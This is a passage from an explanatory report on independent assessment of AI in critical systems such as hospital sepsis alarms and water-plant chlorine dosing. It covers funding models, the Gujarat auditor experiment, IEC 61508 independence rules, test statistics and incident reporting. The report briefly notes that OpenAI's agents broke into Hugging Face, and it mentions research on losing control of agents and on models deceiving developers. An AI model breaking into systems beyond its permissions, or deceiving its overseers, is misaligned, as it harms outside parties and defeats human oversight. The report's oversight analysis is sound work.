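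At a water plant that uses AI to recommend chemical doses, the equivalent records are the recommendations, the doses that staff chose, the sensor readings and every time a safety device activated. A volunteer could review these on the plant's computer without needing the developer's permission. A plant without such a log should start one before requesting an assessment.

Incident records show failures that a planned test may never produce, including mistakes that someone caught in time. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks AI companies to let embedded assessors examine significant cases of real-world harm. But a developer may never hear about a missed alert at a small hospital, and the hospital may also hesitate to share a record that a patient's lawyer could use against it. In the United States, a 2005 law protects certain safety reports that hospitals send to patient safety organisations,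 and outside AI assessors could work under similar protection. But the confidentiality that persuades hospitals to share their records would also limit what the assessors could publish.

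## Who pays, and whether unpaid review is underfunded

Assessors with full access to a hospital's logs still need someone to pay for their time, computers and legal advice. People who favour academic and volunteer review often say that too little money goes into it. Their argument has four steps:

1. Independent review is a public good. One person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else, and it is hard to exclude people who haven't paid.
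2. Most of those who benefit therefore don't pay.
3. Philanthropy fills some of the gap, but it is small and unreliable.
4. Society therefore gets less independent review than it needs.

In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) call the current funding "brittle and unsustainable" and say that donations cannot support a field of the size that governments and the public now want.

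### Who benefits from a review?

The first Michigan study of Epic's sepsis alarm was a public good in this sense, because all of Epic's roughly 170 customers could use the results. Suppose such a study costs $300,000 and is worth $10,000 to each customer. Together they would gain about $1.7 million, but no customer would fund the study alone, and each has a reason to wait for someone else to pay. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute supported the Michigan study, so taxpayers paid for at least part of it.

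Many useful reviews are not public goods. Checking whether the nurses on one ward open their alerts in time mainly benefits that hospital and its patients, so the hospital has good reason to pay for it. If a small hospital can't afford the check, the problem is its budget, and a grant could solve it. The public-good argument applies best to published research on products that many organisations use.

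Developers benefit from review too, and some pay for it. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly to embed evaluators because it considers the work urgent, CNBC reported. But a company that pays voluntarily can decide what to have reviewed and by whom. Kalkar and colleagues cite an economic argument that companies doing something risky know more about the risks than anyone else, yet may spend too little on understanding or reducing them. This makes sense if other people bear much of the harm.

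### Who evaluates the leading models

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, is the best available source on who does this work. It covers 75 system cards, the reports developers publish about a model's abilities and safety, and matches each cited evaluation to the organisation that did it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68 percent were internal, leaving about 166 that were not, or roughly two per system card.

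The same few outside organisations appear in different developers' system cards, and some of them receive money from developers they help to evaluate. Their funding comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and is significantly more concentrated than would be expected by chance. If one large funder stopped funding this work, several evaluators could lose income at once.

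These figures show that outsiders do a minority of the work that developers cite, but they do not show that a lack of money is the reason. Developers ought to test their own models, so their share of the work would probably be large even if outsiders were well funded. Developers also decide which outsiders get access and which work to cite, so a critical university study might never appear in a system card. Evaluators and funders do not disclose all their ties.

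### Fast-growing incomes

The claim that philanthropy is small looks weaker than it did in 2025, at least for the best-known assessors.

| Organisation | Money | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| METR | $13.6 million in contributions in 2024; about $71 million in commitments over six months of 2026 | Studying AI agents' abilities, testing monitoring systems, assessing risks, investigating incidents |
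| AVERI | $7.5 million raised by its launch in January 2026, towards a goal of $13 million for 14 staff | Making outside audits of leading AI developers effective and universal |
| Vals AI | $40 million funding round in August 2026 | Testing how well models do industry-specific tasks |

CNBC reported the figures for METR and Vals AI, and METR described its plans for the money in its *Updates*. The Decoder reported the income of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit co-founded by Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. Vals AI is a for-profit company whose investors presumably expect a return, so its funding is not philanthropy.

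METR raised about five times as much in six months as it received in all of 2024, though the two figures are not directly comparable because donors may pay their commitments over several years. METR reports that its supporters include The Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), Schmidt Sciences, the Pew and Packard foundations, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the British government's AISI. It also earns a small amount from a contract with the European AI Office.

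METR refuses donations from employees of leading AI companies, while AVERI accepts them. Brundage told The Decoder that these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. He may well be right, but a critic could reasonably ask whether AVERI would recommend rules that made its donors' shares less valuable. METR's stricter policy excludes some potential donors, and METR still relies on free computing credits from the companies.

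Koivula and Tlaie put leading companies' yearly capital spending at $19 billion to $100 billion in 2025. METR's $71 million is less than 0.1% of the higher figure. This comparison doesn't show how much review is enough, because that depends on what assessors would find with another million dollars. An assessor with plenty of money but no access might find very little.

The claim that philanthropy is unreliable is better supported, because income that grows fivefold in two years when donors become worried can fall when their concerns change.

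### Little of the new money goes to critical systems

METR's new funding is for research on the most advanced AI agents, particularly on whether their developers could lose control of them. AVERI is a think tank working on what Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* calls "frontier AI auditing". Vals AI comes closer to everyday uses, but benchmarking a model on industry tasks still assesses only the model. None of the plans these organisations have described would fund checks on whether a sepsis alarm works at a small hospital, or whether a water plant's staff can override a bad chemical dose.

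The recipients are also professional assessors. Academics and volunteers can apply for research grants instead, and a few programmes have suited them. In October 2024, the British government opened a programme on systemic AI safety, whose concerns included healthcare and energy, with grants of up to £200,000 per project. The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund, which began in 2023 with more than $10 million from AI companies and philanthropists, funds research on advanced models. Health research agencies can fund studies like Michigan's.

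Routine checking is hard to publish, and it is also hard to fund because such grants usually pay for a project with a novel question and an end date. A hospital whose vendor updates its alarm needs the alarm checked again, perhaps several times a year, long after the grant has run out.

Volunteer groups get even less. Franklin's new grants, for example, will pay security companies and not volunteers who assess AI.

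The underfunding argument is therefore unconvincing for METR but much more convincing for academics and volunteers who want to assess AI in critical systems. The evidence that these groups are underfunded is mostly a lack of visible funding. Nobody seems to have added up what all funders spend on independent review of AI in hospitals or water plants, and some hospitals may be paying for more of it than has been published.

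### Are staff or access scarcer than money?

*The situation we are in* (Haggstrom, 2026) quotes a May 2026 statement by Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, that METR and other independent organisations "feel woefully under-resourced". She wrote that they were struggling to build tests fast enough, respond to developers' safety claims, and carry out all the assessments that companies and governments wanted. But she also told Business Insider, before METR announced the $71 million, that its problem was talent rather than money. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* relays the interview and adds that METR then had about 35 employees and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000.

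METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, is more positive. It credits strong interest from candidates and generous donors for several excellent hires, some from top PhD programmes. METR wrote the report for its supporters, so it had reason to stress success. The statements can all be true if METR can hire good people, but not as quickly as its work is growing.

METR's own figures support Barnes's point about money. If METR employed 50 people and paid each $503,000 a year, $71 million would cover their salaries for nearly three years, not counting computing and other costs. Most of them presumably earn less.

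An employer with more money can attract more of the available talent. METR promises salaries "competitive with top AI labs", which few universities could offer. Hashim (2026) notes in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that American professors of philosophy, political science and economics earn median salaries of between $80,000 and $124,000, while an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much. Several well-known academics in these fields had just left for AI companies. Larger grants might have kept some of them, but Hashim suspects that access is an even stronger attraction than pay, because people who want to understand the most advanced AI can see it only from inside these companies.

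New money can also move experts between organisations without increasing the number of experts. A researcher whom METR hires from a PhD programme might otherwise have assessed AI at a university. Training more people takes years, so a sudden rise in donations will at first raise salaries more than it increases the amount of review.

Funding cannot give reviewers access that a developer refuses to grant. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two experts quoted by Common Dreams said that, as far as they knew, only people with OpenAI's consent had examined the incident. They wanted a federal body that could compel documents and testimony. METR's requests were also largely about access. It wanted outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

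Supporters of licensed assessors think a law could ease all these shortages. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) accepts that most of the expertise is inside AI companies, but denies that technical talent is what the field lacks and predicts that the federal FRONTIER Act would draw in engineers and auditors. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* makes a similar prediction, and says today's assessors rely on "whatever access they can negotiate". The prediction is plausible, since guaranteed demand for audits would give people a reason to train for the work. But the field would take time to grow, and most of the new assessors would assess frontier developers.

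Access is probably the tightest limit on assessing the most advanced models, followed by staff and then money. The order may well be different for a sepsis alarm. The hospital can provide the logs if it wants to, although negotiations with outsiders can be slow. Far more people can compare risk scores with patients' records, or watch how a ward handles alerts, than can study the internals of a frontier model. Many already work in hospitals and universities but lack paid time to do the work and repeat it.

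### An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

More money would do little good if it made assessors reluctant to report faults. The best evidence on how payment affects an assessor's findings comes from factory audits. In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report a two-year experiment they ran with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India.

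Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to have a yearly environmental audit. In the group studied, each plant chose and paid a private auditor. The auditor visited three times a year, measured pollution in the plant's air and waste water, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

The system's rules were sensible. The regulator re-certified audit teams every two years and could decertify those that filed false reports. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying an average of only 24,000 rupees (nearly $500) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were apparently not taking all the measurements they reported.

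The researchers took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly assigned about half to a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
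- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced checks at plants under the old system. They found that 29 percent of the auditors' readings there falsely showed pollution below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they looked believable and attracted little attention. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Some firms audited plants under both systems at the same time, and the difference remained when the researchers compared each firm's audits under the two systems. The new system therefore changed how auditors behaved rather than just selecting more honest ones.

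About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. They also had the most to fear, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for the worst offenders.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped on its own. They also did not test whether plants would accept a levy, because they raised the money for the central pool themselves. They warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

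### Applying the Gujarat results to AI

Under Gujarat's old system, auditors needed certificates, which they could lose, and rotation was compulsory. Yet many reports were false while clients chose and paid the auditors, which suggests that licences may not be enough to keep AI assessors honest. Illinois will still let developers choose and pay their assessors. Koivula and Tlaie recommend rotating assessors, which may help but was not enough in Gujarat.

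The repeat measurements would also work well for a sepsis alarm. If assessors reported the share of sepsis cases that an alarm catches at 50 hospitals, a second team could recalculate the figure from the same records at ten of them, chosen at random. Universities could do this, as engineering colleges did in Gujarat. The work is limited, and the second team would not have to run the whole assessment system. The two teams would first have to agree on a definition of sepsis, or they would repeat the dispute between Epic and Michigan.

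A laboratory can measure the sulphur dioxide in a chimney, but no instrument can reliably show whether a frontier model would deceive its developer. Two honest assessors might reach different conclusions, as NeurIPS reviewers often do. A bonus for agreeing with a second assessor could then reward people for giving the conventional answer.

Random assignment also works best when there are many suitable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, all certified to do the same job. Brundage and colleagues describe the assessors of frontier AI as a small number of specialised groups, often focused on particular risks. A random draw might assign a group that specialises in biological risks to test a model's hacking ability.

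There is no evidence that METR or similar groups fake results, as some of Gujarat's auditors apparently did. Their more likely problem is pressure not to offend the companies that give them access. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too closely tied to Anthropic and too thinly staffed to check it, even though Anthropic does not pay it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. A central pool would not change any of this. A legal right of access would at least prevent a company from denying an assessor its next assignment because of an unfavourable report.

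Gujarat's plants probably cut pollution because a regulator read the reports and could punish the plants. Better-paid and more honest assessors would achieve less if nobody could act on their findings.

### Five ways to pay

Credit ratings show what can happen when the assessed company pays the assessor. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid government-designated agencies to rate securities, including many backed by risky mortgages. As Kalkar and colleagues explain, a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Investors relied on the ratings and lost heavily when the housing market fell.

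Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that support this account. Griffin and Tang found that rating agency staff who monitored existing securities judged them more accurately than colleagues in the part of the agency that brought in business. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings of the same company differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

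There are several alternatives, each of which separates the money from the choice of reviewer to a different degree.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the reviewer | Main weakness for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit ratings before 2008 | The company selling the security | The same company | Lenient reviewers win more business |
| Levy for US audit oversight | Public companies and broker-dealers, by law | The oversight board uses its own inspectors | Needs legislation |
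| UK skilled-person review | The firm under review | The regulator or the firm | Needs a regulator with the power to order it |
| Health Effects Institute | The US government and vehicle makers | The institute and its independent committees | Either side could withdraw its money |
| Voluntary AI fund (proposed) | AI companies, perhaps with philanthropists | The fund | Companies can stop paying |

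The American levy funds the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron scandal. Companies still choose and pay their own auditors, and the board inspects the auditors' work, somewhat like the repeat visits in Gujarat. Under a different law, drug companies pay fees that help fund the FDA's reviews of new drugs. In both cases, companies have to pay even if they dislike the result.

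In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority can order a review of a bank or other financial firm by an outside expert, known as a skilled person. The firm pays even when the regulator appoints the expert. A health regulator with a similar power could order a review of a hospital alarm after it missed a series of cases. Such a power would suit investigations better than routine checks, because the regulator first has to notice a problem.

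The Health Effects Institute funds research on air pollution with money from the Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry, which often disagree about how strict the rules should be. One committee oversees the research and another reviews the results, both independently of the sponsors. In the late 1990s, industry groups questioned two influential American studies that linked fine particles to early deaths. The institute commissioned an academic team led by a University of Ottawa researcher to reanalyse the original data, some of which was confidential. In 2000 the team largely confirmed the findings, so carmakers had helped pay for a result that supported stricter rules.

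Koivula and Tlaie propose a voluntary fund for AI, run by an independent nonprofit that would choose the assessors. Each leading company might contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution they estimated in 2025 at $10 million to $50 million. Companies could set up the fund without waiting for a law, but a company could also leave after a bad report. Anthropic has said it would like funding to come from pooled or government sources in the long term. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, has a trust that protects its members from dismissal by Meta. The trust began with $130 million over six years, but the board still depends on Meta to add more.

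Kalkar and colleagues would require companies to pay into a fund whose administrator chose the assessors. Neither the companies nor the assessors would help govern the fund. A company could object to an assessor that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked a necessary skill, but could not pick a replacement. The fund would pay assessors for completing agreed stages of the work, with nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more faults. This is compatible with Gujarat's bonuses, which rewarded accuracy rather than high readings. The fund would also keep a reserve for repeating assessments, and neither the companies nor the first assessor could veto its use.

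### Which models could pay academics and volunteers?

A fund that assessed companies must pay into is probably the best long-term source of money for academics. Because the fund would award the grants, a company could not threaten to withdraw a university's money. Kalkar and colleagues propose setting aside part of the fund for open, time-limited grants to new assessors and for methods that anyone can reuse. The fund could also pay universities to repeat a sample of other assessors' work.

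Such a fund could cover one widely used product without being large. Epic's figures from August 2025 suggest that about 200 organisations were using one version or the other of its sepsis model. If each paid $5,000 a year, or Epic paid it for them, the fund would receive about $1 million a year, which might support a permanent university team to test each update at several hospitals, including small ones. The amount is only illustrative, but at this scale the main obstacle is getting 200 organisations to contribute when each would prefer that the others did.

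However, academics who depend on a fund may try to please its administrator. If one body decides on every grant, researchers will hesitate to criticise its methods or its favourite assessors. Multi-year grants and multiple funders would reduce this pressure. Joint funding like the Health Effects Institute's also helps, because the sponsors want different answers and each has a reason to watch for bias towards the other.

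Academics could occasionally earn money from skilled-person reviews, but the income would be too unpredictable to plan a university post around, because a regulator may or may not order a review. An academic whom the reviewed firm appoints would also have the same reason to be lenient as any other paid reviewer.

Volunteers need a different kind of support, since paying them a fee for each review would make them contractors. Funding can instead cover expenses such as travel, insurance, secure computers and a coordinator who matches volunteers with hospitals. A public grant or a compulsory fund could pay for these without giving any developer control over the reviewers. Volunteers should refuse payment from a vendor for reviewing its own product, however small the sum.

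## What review capacity a critical deployment needs

Reviewers of a critical system also need the right skills and someone with the power to act on their findings. Suppose a water utility wants AI to set its chlorine dose. Too little chlorine can let dangerous germs reach taps, and far too much can make the water harmful. A full review would need nine capacities.

| Capacity | What reviewers would use it for at the plant |
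|---|---|
| Knowledge of the sector | Recognising that a storm changes the river water and so the dose it needs |
| Safety engineering | Working out how each part could fail, what would happen next and what would stop it |
| AI testing | Finding conditions in which the model chooses a dangerous dose |
| Security | Checking whether an intruder could alter the model, its sensor readings or the pumps |
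| Study of how people use the system | Watching whether operators notice a bad dose and can take over in time |
| Statistics | Deciding how many trials are enough and what the results show |
| Secure handling of evidence | Protecting the plant's layout and the developer's code |
| Monitoring after deployment | Noticing when the system gets worse, perhaps after an update or in a new season |
| Authority to demand a response | Making someone repair the system or switch it off |

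The International Electrotechnical Commission, which publishes the safety standard IEC 61508, expects people who work on safety systems to know the industry, the technology, safety engineering and the law. Hardly anyone knows all of these, so a review needs a team. In a draft of the standard, IEC (1997) adds that checks on the competence of people who do safety work should be stricter when a failure would do more harm or the design is newer.

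Safety researchers often neglect to study how people use a system. *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Preston, Sujan and Habli, 2025) reviewed 22 projects on the safety of AI and robots in settings such as hospitals, ships and mines. Only one, on AI for the Welsh ambulance service, used a method for studying the wider work system. Its researchers interviewed and observed staff to learn how people, tasks, tools, the organisation and its surroundings affected one another. The count may overstate the neglect, because Preston and colleagues favour this approach and some of the other projects asked narrow technical questions that may not have needed it. But all 22 belonged to a programme on assuring safety, so ordinary developers probably study the wider work system even less often.

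### How independent the assessor must be

IEC 61508 covers electronic and programmable safety systems in many industries. Under the standard, the assessor should be more independent when the possible harm is greater. The table is based on the 1997 draft.

| Possible consequence | Minimum independence |
|---|---|
| Minor injury | Independent person |
| Serious permanent injury, or one death | Independent person or department |
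| Deaths of several people | Independent department or organisation |
| Deaths of very many people | Independent organisation |

An independent person has no part in the work under assessment, an independent department is separate from the departments that do the work, and an independent organisation has separate management and resources. Where the table gives two options, the choice depends on the case. *Programmable Electronic Mining Systems* (Sammarco and Fries, 2003), US government guidance that adapts the standard for mines, lists reasons to choose the more independent assessor, including a complex design, new technology and a lack of service history. All three are common with AI.

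The standard has a similar table based on safety integrity levels (SILs), which state how reliably a safety function must work. At SIL 1, a function that operates only occasionally may fail up to one in ten times when needed, and at SIL 4 fewer than one in 10,000 times. Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments* gives the table from the current 2010 edition, in which the assessor also changes from an independent person to an independent organisation as the SIL rises.

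Under IEC 61508, an "independent organisation" can belong to the company that makes the system. Omron, which makes industrial controls, says a large company may use its own safety experts if their management and resources are separate from the developers'. A small company may have to hire outsiders even to find an independent person. An in-house team could therefore satisfy the standard without providing an independent assessment as defined here, because the company could still direct the team.

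Predicting when a pump will need a new bearing is a low-risk use of AI at the water plant. If the prediction is wrong, the pump stops and a spare takes over. The worst likely result is a minor injury during an unplanned repair, so one competent person who had no part in the project, such as a volunteer engineer, could do the assessment.

If AI sets the chlorine dose without human approval, a failure could make many people ill and perhaps kill some. At least an independent department should therefore assess the system, and because the technology is new, there is good reason to use an independent organisation. The utility could rely less on the AI for safety by installing a guard, a simple device that blocks unsafe doses, but the guard would then need the most rigorous assessment.

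A sepsis alarm is harder to place in the table. One missed case may lead to one death, and at that level of harm the table lists an independent person or department as sufficient. But many hospitals may use the same model, and Bloomfield and Rushby warn that minor risks can become intolerable when AI repeats them on a vast scale. It would be sensible for an outside organisation to assess the product and for a separate department at each hospital to check the local setup.

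Kalkar and colleagues suggest other reasons to call in an independent verification organisation, including how much the AI does on its own, how vulnerable the affected people are and whether those people can contest a decision. The IEC table does not directly cover these factors.

A utility also has to decide which standard to follow. The engineering company ABB says that IEC 61511, the related standard for process industries, is less strict about independence and does not link it to consequences or SILs. The utility should choose early. Intertek's *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026) reports that many organisations discover that their assessors are not independent enough only when those assessors are already part of the project team. Intertek sells independent assessments, so it benefits if companies worry about this, but the problem is plausible.

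### How many tests are enough?

Suppose a system fails in a fraction *p* of trials, and the result of one trial does not affect the next. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, testers need enough trials that a system with a failure rate of *p* would have at most a 5 percent chance of passing them all:

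(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* for small *p*, *n* must be at least about 3/*p*.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures | Time at one trial an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 12.5 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | About 4 months |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | About 34 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | About 340,000 years |

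If the AI chooses a dose every hour, a failure rate of one in 1,000 means almost nine bad doses a year, while one in 100,000 means a bad dose about every 11 years. To rule out a rate of one in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 trials if they allow for no failures and about 4,700 if they allow for one.

Safety engineers would consider one in 1,000 a low standard. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) associate it with "weak" assurance. Passenger aircraft need a catastrophic failure rate of about one in a billion per flight hour. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that showing this by testing alone would take around 115,000 years, or more than 100 years with 1,000 copies running at once. Their figure is lower than the one in the table because they use a less demanding rule, under which a system that has run for *n* hours without a failure has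 about an even chance of getting through another *n* hours.

The arithmetic is valid only under certain assumptions:

- The trials must represent real use. A test in a dry summer shows little about the muddy water that follows a spring flood.
- The trials must be independent. The river barely changes from one hour to the next, so 24 hourly doses may provide little more evidence than one.
- Testers must be able to recognise a failure. If a faulty sensor reports that the water is fine, they will count a bad dose as a success.
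- The system and its surroundings must stay the same, both during the test and afterwards.

The third assumption can take a lot of work to satisfy. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for Britain's nuclear regulator, points out that in most uses of AI a person has to define the right answer or judge the output. If this took five minutes per trial, 3,000 trials would take 250 hours and 300,000 would take 25,000 hours, or about 14 years of full-time work.

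### Updates and spot checks

An update, a new sensor or a change in the water supply can invalidate earlier test results. When conventional software is updated, engineers can often work out which parts are affected and retest those. Adelard writes that any change to an AI model's training is likely to require revalidating the whole model, because even reordering the same training data can change its behaviour.

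If the developer updates the dosing model every three months, each version runs for about 2,190 hours. Even if every hour counted as an independent trial, no version would reach the 3,000 trials needed to rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000.

The utility could save time by replaying thousands of recorded cases through the new version. But the records show only what happened after the dose given at the time, so an expert would have to judge any different dose the new version chose. The developer should not see all the cases, because it could then tune the model to pass them.

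Spot checks are much better at showing that a model is unsafe than at showing that it is safe. If a model fails one time in ten, 50 random checks have a 99.5 percent chance of exposing at least one failure. If it fails one time in 1,000, the chance is only 5 percent. Fifty clean results rule out only failure rates above about 6 percent, and a rate just below that would still be far too high for chlorine dosing.

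Spot checks find more faults when testers choose difficult cases, and volunteers can help most by choosing them. A tester who finds that heavy rain makes the model stop adding chlorine has shown a serious fault with one example. But a clean result on hand-picked cases can't be used to estimate the failure rate, because those cases are not a random sample of real use.

Testers of conventional software concentrate on unusual inputs, and can often assume that the software will behave predictably on the inputs between them. Adelard warns that this assumption may not hold for AI, which sometimes fails far from any obviously difficult case. A model that sets chemical doses for water treatment could handle both clear and very muddy water correctly and still choose a dangerous dose for moderately muddy water.

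### Making up for what tests cannot show

Aircraft makers achieve very low failure rates by combining tests with a thorough understanding of the design. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a statistical method for this. If reviewers have good reason to be 95 percent confident that a system contains no faults, *n* hours of operation without a failure can justify expecting about 10*n* more. They think engineers cannot yet understand how a machine-learning model works internally well enough to have that confidence.

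They recommend surrounding the AI with simpler parts that engineers do understand, such as the guard on the chlorine pump. If the AI chooses a dangerous dose one time in 1,000, and the guard fails to block such a dose one time in 1,000, a dangerous dose would reach the water one time in a million. Showing this directly would take 3 million trials, while showing each part's failure rate separately would take 3,000 trials per part.

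The calculation holds only if the AI and the guard fail independently. If both rely on the same chlorine sensor, a fault in it could make the AI choose a bad dose and the guard accept it. Reviewers should ask for a second sensor, preferably of a different kind, and check what else the two parts share, such as a power supply.

Another approach, which Bloomfield and Rushby call bootstrapping, is to introduce a system in stages and use each stage as evidence for the next, larger one. The utility might first let the AI make small changes to the dose, and widen its range after a few months without a failure. The first users face more risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this ethical if the risk is acceptable from the start. They would not rely on a good record without prior evidence about the design.

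### What to challenge in a safety case

Suppose the developer claims in its safety case that the dosing system is safe because the model's outputs matched experienced operators' decisions in 99.9 percent of 3,000 recorded cases. Reviewers should question almost every part of this argument.

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish what a test measured from the more useful claim someone wants to draw from it. Here the test measured agreement with operators, but the utility wants to know whether the water will be safe. Reviewers should look at the three cases of disagreement, since one of them might have poisoned the town. They should also ask whether the evidence fits another explanation. If the right dose rarely changes, a program that repeated the previous hour's dose might also have agreed with operators almost every time.

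The test data need the same scrutiny. Adelard wants developers to show that their data are relevant, trustworthy and sufficient. Developers often split one set of records into training and test data, so a fault in the records affects both. For example, a model might learn to detect disease in X-rays by recognising the name of the hospital that supplied most of the positive cases. It would do well on test images from the same collection but fail elsewhere. The utility's records may not cover a major flood or chemical spill, when a correct dose would matter most.

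Reviewers should examine the list of hazards before the test results, because even a perfect test will not reveal a danger nobody considered. In one established method, reviewers ask what would happen if each output were wrong, late or missing. For example, a late dose could matter if the river changed quickly. Bloomfield and Rushby regard identifying hazards, and checking that the safety requirements deal with them, as among the hardest and most failure-prone parts of the process.

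The safety case may also rely on an operator to correct the AI. Adelard warns that a person in the loop is not enough unless that person can tell when to intervene and has time to make the system safe. An operator who sees only a recommended dose may have no way to know that it is wrong. Operators may also lose the skill to choose a dose themselves once AI does it every day. Reviewers could add a few bad recommendations to a simulation and time how long operators take to catch them.

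They also should not rely on the model's own confidence estimates, because Adelard found little evidence that these match the chance that an output is correct.

The people who write and review safety cases tend to look for evidence that the system is safe. To counter this, Bloomfield and Rushby propose recording specific doubts in the safety case, such as "the guard may share a sensor with the AI". The developer must then refute each doubt or explicitly accept the remaining risk. Reviewers can also write a counter-case, which argues that the system is not safe. Volunteers and academics could write counter-cases well, because they need no authority over the developer to do so.

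Britain's nuclear industry requires evidence that the makers of safety software followed excellent practice and that independent assessors checked the result thoroughly. Adelard argues that AI makes both kinds of evidence harder to provide. Good practice in AI development is still changing, and assessors often have to test a model without understanding how it works. Adelard concludes that AI components cannot currently achieve the reliability of conventional software, except perhaps in the simplest uses. A plant might still be able to justify using AI if the wider system can tolerate its failures and the benefits outweigh the remaining risk.

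Adelard largely agrees with Bloomfield and Rushby, but their views are not entirely independent, since Bloomfield co-wrote Adelard's 2021 report for the same regulator. Other researchers put more trust in careful training and testing of the AI itself. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that many systems will need both approaches. A self-driving car's guard, for example, may itself need AI to recognise a pedestrian. The chlorine guard does not need AI, because a simple device can compare a dose with a limit.

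### Getting faults fixed

Sammarco and Fries recommend that an assessment end in acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection, with a list of problems for the supplier to resolve. For systems whose failure could threaten life, they recommend that a third party reassess the system every year, and preferably every six months, to examine changes to the equipment and its use.

A public audit can also put pressure on companies that assessors have no power over. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of commercial software that classified faces as male or female. It named three companies and showed that their products made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, added two companies, and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

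| Company | Named in the first audit? | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

All three named companies improved, and all three did better in 2018 than the two newcomers, Amazon and Kairos. This suggests that public criticism worked, but nobody knows how the newcomers had performed earlier, so they may have been improving too. The second audit also used the same photographs as the first. These companies could update an online product for every customer at once, whereas a hospital or water plant may have to install and check each new version itself.

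### Reporting flaws and incidents

A reporting system can keep collecting evidence, unlike a public audit, which happens once. Commercial aviation has a particularly strong reporting system. Airlines report incidents promptly, investigators look for the cause, and the FAA can order every operator of an aircraft type to correct a fault. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model in which finding and repairing faults this way greatly improves long-term safety, even if some repairs are imperfect.

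AI has no equivalent that covers every sector. In the United States, manufacturers of medical devices must tell the FDA when a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, and hospitals must report such deaths. Anyone can also report voluntarily. These rules are much less useful when the FDA does not treat software as a medical device.

Water utilities must warn customers within 24 hours if they break a drinking-water standard in a way that could immediately harm health. The notice protects those customers, but the utility need not state in it whether AI chose the chemical dose. Another town that uses the same AI model may therefore never learn that its own system has the same fault.

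California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Members of the public can also report them. But the law addresses catastrophic risks, so it would not cover a dosing error by a small specialist model.

The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project, covers many more kinds of AI and accepts reports from anyone. It depends heavily on news stories, and journalists are unlikely to hear about a bad dose that an operator caught in time.

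Reviewers also need a way to report flaws that have not yet caused an incident. In computer security, the person who finds a flaw usually tells the maker privately and agrees with them on when to publish it. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a similar system for AI, with a standard report form and a way to send each report to every company affected. For the dosing system, a good report would give the software version, the sensor readings, the dose the model chose and the steps needed to reproduce the fault.

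Until such a system exists, a utility could use its contract to require the developer to answer a serious report within a few days, tell other customers about it and pay for a retest. If the developer missed the deadline, the plant would return to manual dosing.

### Who can supply each capacity?

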